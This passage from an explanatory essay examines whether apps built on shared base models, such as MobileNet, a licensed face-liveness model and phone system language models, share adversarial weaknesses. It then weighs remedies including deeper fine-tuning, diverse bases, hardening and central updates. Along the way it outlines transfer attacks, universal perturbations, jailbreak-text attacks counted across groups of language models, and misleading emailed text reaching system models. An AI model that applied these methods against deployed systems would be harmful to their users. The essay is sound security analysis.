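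Even a high ratio doesn't prove that the apps share a weakness, because some pictures are hard for any model. Suppose 5% of the altered pictures are so unclear that each app misreads them 85% of the time, each app misreads 6% of the rest, and the failures are otherwise independent. Each app then misreads about 10% of the pictures overall, and all three misread about 3.1%. The ratio is about 31, although the apps may have nothing in common.

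Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found this effect in language models. They examined answers from 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and from 451 models to 11,994 harder ones. Measures that ignored question difficulty showed strongly correlated errors. When the researchers accounted for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

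The correction can also hide a real monoculture. If all the models in a comparison share a weakness, the questions that expose it look difficult. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with models that predict people's incomes. Forty models of one type seemed unrelated when the researchers compared them only with each other, but looked correlated when the researchers added other types. A study of apps built on MobileNet would therefore need to include apps built on other models.

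No study appears to have measured how often different phone apps fail on the same input. Huang, Hu and Chen tested each of their ten models on its own set of pictures, and Huang and Chen attacked 53 apps one at a time. Hu and colleagues came closest by trying the same altered pictures on the Android and iPhone versions of an app. But they reported how often the pictures fooled each version, not how many fooled both, and the two versions came from the same developer.

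Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing the same altered pictures to several plant-identification apps, some built on MobileNet and some not. Suitable data already exist for deepfake detectors, because Mamede and colleagues released 240,000 altered images and the full results for every pair of their 60 detectors.

### One input or one method

An attacker might fool many apps with a single input, or use a single method to prepare a new input for each app. Only the single-input attack fits the potato comparison, in which the same disease killed every plant.

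Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure how close a group of models is to a monoculture. They count the altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a chosen share of the models, and divide by the number of models. For ten models, the score is 0.1 if one input fools them all and 1 if each model requires a different input.

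Finding the smallest set of inputs is too slow for large models, so a step-by-step search estimates the score instead. Each step looks for an input that fools as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats with the rest. The estimate may be higher than the true score because the search can miss an input that would have fooled more models at once.

They first tried this on classifiers of handwritten digits. A group with different architectures and training methods scored higher than less varied groups, meaning an attacker needed more inputs. They then trained 20 varied classifiers on labels from one teacher model. The number of inputs needed fell substantially, but testing each classifier separately would not have revealed this, because their individual resistance hardly changed.

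Each attack on a language model added text to a harmful request, and it succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer. The researchers trained two groups of models on the same outputs, first from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model.

| Group | Before training | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
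|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight more varied models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Part of the fall may reflect a general weakening of the models' safety training. Comparing them with models that each learned from a different teacher would separate that weakening from the effect of sharing a teacher. Learning from a teacher's outputs also differs from keeping a public model's layers, so the effect may not be the same size for models fine-tuned from MobileNet.

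Huang and Chen attacked 38 real apps using one method with many inputs, since each app needed its own surrogate. Apps that each need their own altered pictures get the highest score on the measure above, even if one program can prepare them all.

Whether attackers can reuse their tools across apps depends more on the file format than on the public base model. If every developer replaced MobileNet with a different base model but kept using TensorFlow Lite, an attacker could still rebuild all of the models with the same tools.

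### Four premises and three cases

The argument that reuse creates a monoculture has four premises: the apps share a base, the base gives them a shared weakness, an attacker can reach many of the apps with inputs that exploit it, and nobody can fix it quickly. The next table applies these premises to three cases.

| Premise | Liveness model in 81 apps | Flower and skin lesion classifiers on one MobileNet | System language model |
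|---|---|---|---|
| Common base | Yes, identical files | Yes | Yes, on phones with the same version |
| Common weakness | Likely | Partly | Likely |
| Inputs that reach many apps | Yes | No | Yes, for widely distributed text |
| No quick correction | Possibly | Yes | Usually not |

#### The liveness model

SenseTime's model for telling a live face from a photograph comes closest to meeting all four premises. The attacker is also the user, so no one else has to open an altered file. Someone who found a way to make a photograph pass as a live face could try it in each of the 81 apps.

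Some evidence suggests that one alteration can work repeatedly on video. Mamede and colleagues describe earlier work by Neekhara and colleagues, who made a single pattern that they could add to different frames and videos. The pattern also misled deepfake detection systems they hadn't used to make it. Deepfake detection is related to the task SenseTime's model performs, but the result doesn't show that the same approach works on that model.

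Sun and colleagues studied how to steal the model rather than how to fool it, so its weakness to altered pictures is an inference. An app may also compare the face with a stored picture or run further checks on a server. Developers got the model from SenseTime as a finished product, so the case is not evidence about the risks of fine-tuning public models.

#### The flower and skin lesion classifiers

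If two developers freeze the same MobileNet backbone, their apps inherit some of the same sensitivities. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) argues that if attacks prepared on a public model for reading brain signals succeed against private models adapted from it, the weakness is a risk for all those models rather than a fault in one of them.

The argument is weaker for these two apps because one receives pictures of flowers and the other pictures of skin. An attacker could look for one pattern that misleads both apps when added to their usual pictures, but would still have to get it into photographs that two unrelated people take. Even an attack that works on any model built from a public one, which is the aim of *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, would not get the pattern into those photographs.

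Two apps that identify flowers would be a better example, since users could run the same altered picture from a website through both, but the harm would be small. A shared base model would matter more for apps that filter forbidden images, because someone trying to get a picture past the filter can upload the same file to several services.

The fourth premise holds in all of these examples. If the weakness is in MobileNet, Google can publish a better version, but this doesn't change the copies already in apps.

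#### The system language model

Apps that use the same version of a phone's built-in language model share all its weights, and ordinary text can reach many of these apps. An attacker could email a misleading passage to a million people, and every app that used the built-in model to summarise the email would give it the passage. The results might still differ between apps because of their prompts and the system's filters.

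Asking the same model several times provides little protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often language models made the same mistakes on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as *N* forecasters with correlated errors:

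*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten different models are worth only about 2.2.

Phones with different versions of a system model may also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more closely correlated among models from the same company. This suggests that Apple's two models, or Google's versions of Gemini Nano, may share more errors than models from different companies do. However, Jo and colleagues' results mean that part of the measured correlation may come from difficult questions.

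The best direct evidence comes from a smaller system model, the message filter that Agyemang and colleagues misled with invisible characters. A spammer can send the same text to everyone, so the filter meets the first three premises. Apple could fix the filter centrally, although it has left some filter files unchanged for years.

### Remedies

#### Deeper fine-tuning

Developers can make their model differ more from the public one by retraining more of its layers. In Huang and Chen's tests with flower pictures, attacks from the public MobileNetV2 alone succeeded on 11 of 50 pictures when the whole backbone was frozen, and on 6 of 50 after deeper fine-tuning. But the success rate of attacks from their improved surrogates rose from 48% to between 56% and 66%.

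The first difference is small enough to be chance, but the two results are compatible. Deeper fine-tuning may make it harder for one input to fool many apps, but not make any single app safer from an attacker who studies it. Bommasani and colleagues found that fine-tuned models fail together less than models made by feature extraction, which supports this view. The main evidence against it is Arakelyan and colleagues' attack on the backbone's features, which remained effective after full retraining.

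Retraining more layers also takes more computing and more labelled pictures. Many developers start from a public model because they have too few pictures, so this remedy is least practical for them.

#### Different bases

Different developers could choose different public models, or one developer could combine several. Huang and Chen proposed the second option, in which the models vote on each answer, but didn't test it.

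The benefit of having three models vote depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose an attack fools each model 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack fools a majority 2.8% of the time. If the models always fail together, it still succeeds 10% of the time, and the developer has tripled the storage and computing without making the attack less likely to succeed.

Models with different architectures may still share errors if they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from random choices during training from errors that come from the data. Retraining with different random choices can reduce shared errors of the first kind, but it can't help with a rare case that is missing from the data, because every model will lack the same information.

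If a fraction *p* of all cases belongs to a rare group, a dataset of *m* examples has a (1 − *p*)ᵐ chance of containing none of them. This chance is about 37% when *m* = 1/*p*, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the extra data any method needs grows with the logarithm of the desired reduction in joint error. The theorem concerns ordinary errors, but it is a reason to doubt that several base models trained on ImageNet are as good as several independent ones.

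In addition, few developers are likely to choose a less accurate base model voluntarily to increase diversity across apps, because their own app would be less accurate while other developers' users would get part of the benefit.

#### A hardened common base

Another approach is to keep the common base and make it more resistant to attack. Schneier recalls Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard it. Shafahi and colleagues found that models made by feature extraction can inherit resistance from their base. The publisher would pay for the extra training once, but every app built on the base might lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

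However, hardened models can also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes tests that changed only the hardened part of a system. Attacks prepared on an ordinary CLIP model transferred poorly to hardened ones, but attacks transferred better between parts that hardening had made sensitive to similar changes. If publishers all harden their models in the same way, an attacker who gets around one defence may get around several.

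The protection may also depend on the data. Mamede and colleagues cite a study by Serrano and colleagues in which adversarial training helped less reliably when the attacker and defender had used different datasets. If a base model was hardened on ImageNet, a developer would need to test it on skin lesions before relying on it for them.

#### Hiding the model's origin

Huang and Chen also suggest that developers rename a model's layers and encrypt its labels. These changes are easy to make and would make it harder for an attacker to identify the public base model or collect suitable pictures. But they leave the weakness in place, and an attacker who rebuilds the model from its file doesn't need to know the base. Renaming layers would also hide the model from surveys that compare layer names, so the number of apps with a common base would seem to fall.

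#### Central updates

A supplier that controls the model on users' phones can replace it in many apps at once. Schneier says worms don't infect every vulnerable computer partly because software patches are distributed quickly. System models and Google's unbundled kits can be updated in a similar way, but they make apps more dependent on one company.

Fixing a model is also less certain than fixing ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a bug completely, but retraining a network usually only makes adversarial examples less successful.

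A central update can't repair a MobileNet backbone inside an app, because the classifier's weights fit the old backbone's features. The developer would have to get the new backbone, retrain the classifier on the original pictures and release a new version of the app. A developer who no longer has the pictures would first need to collect new ones.
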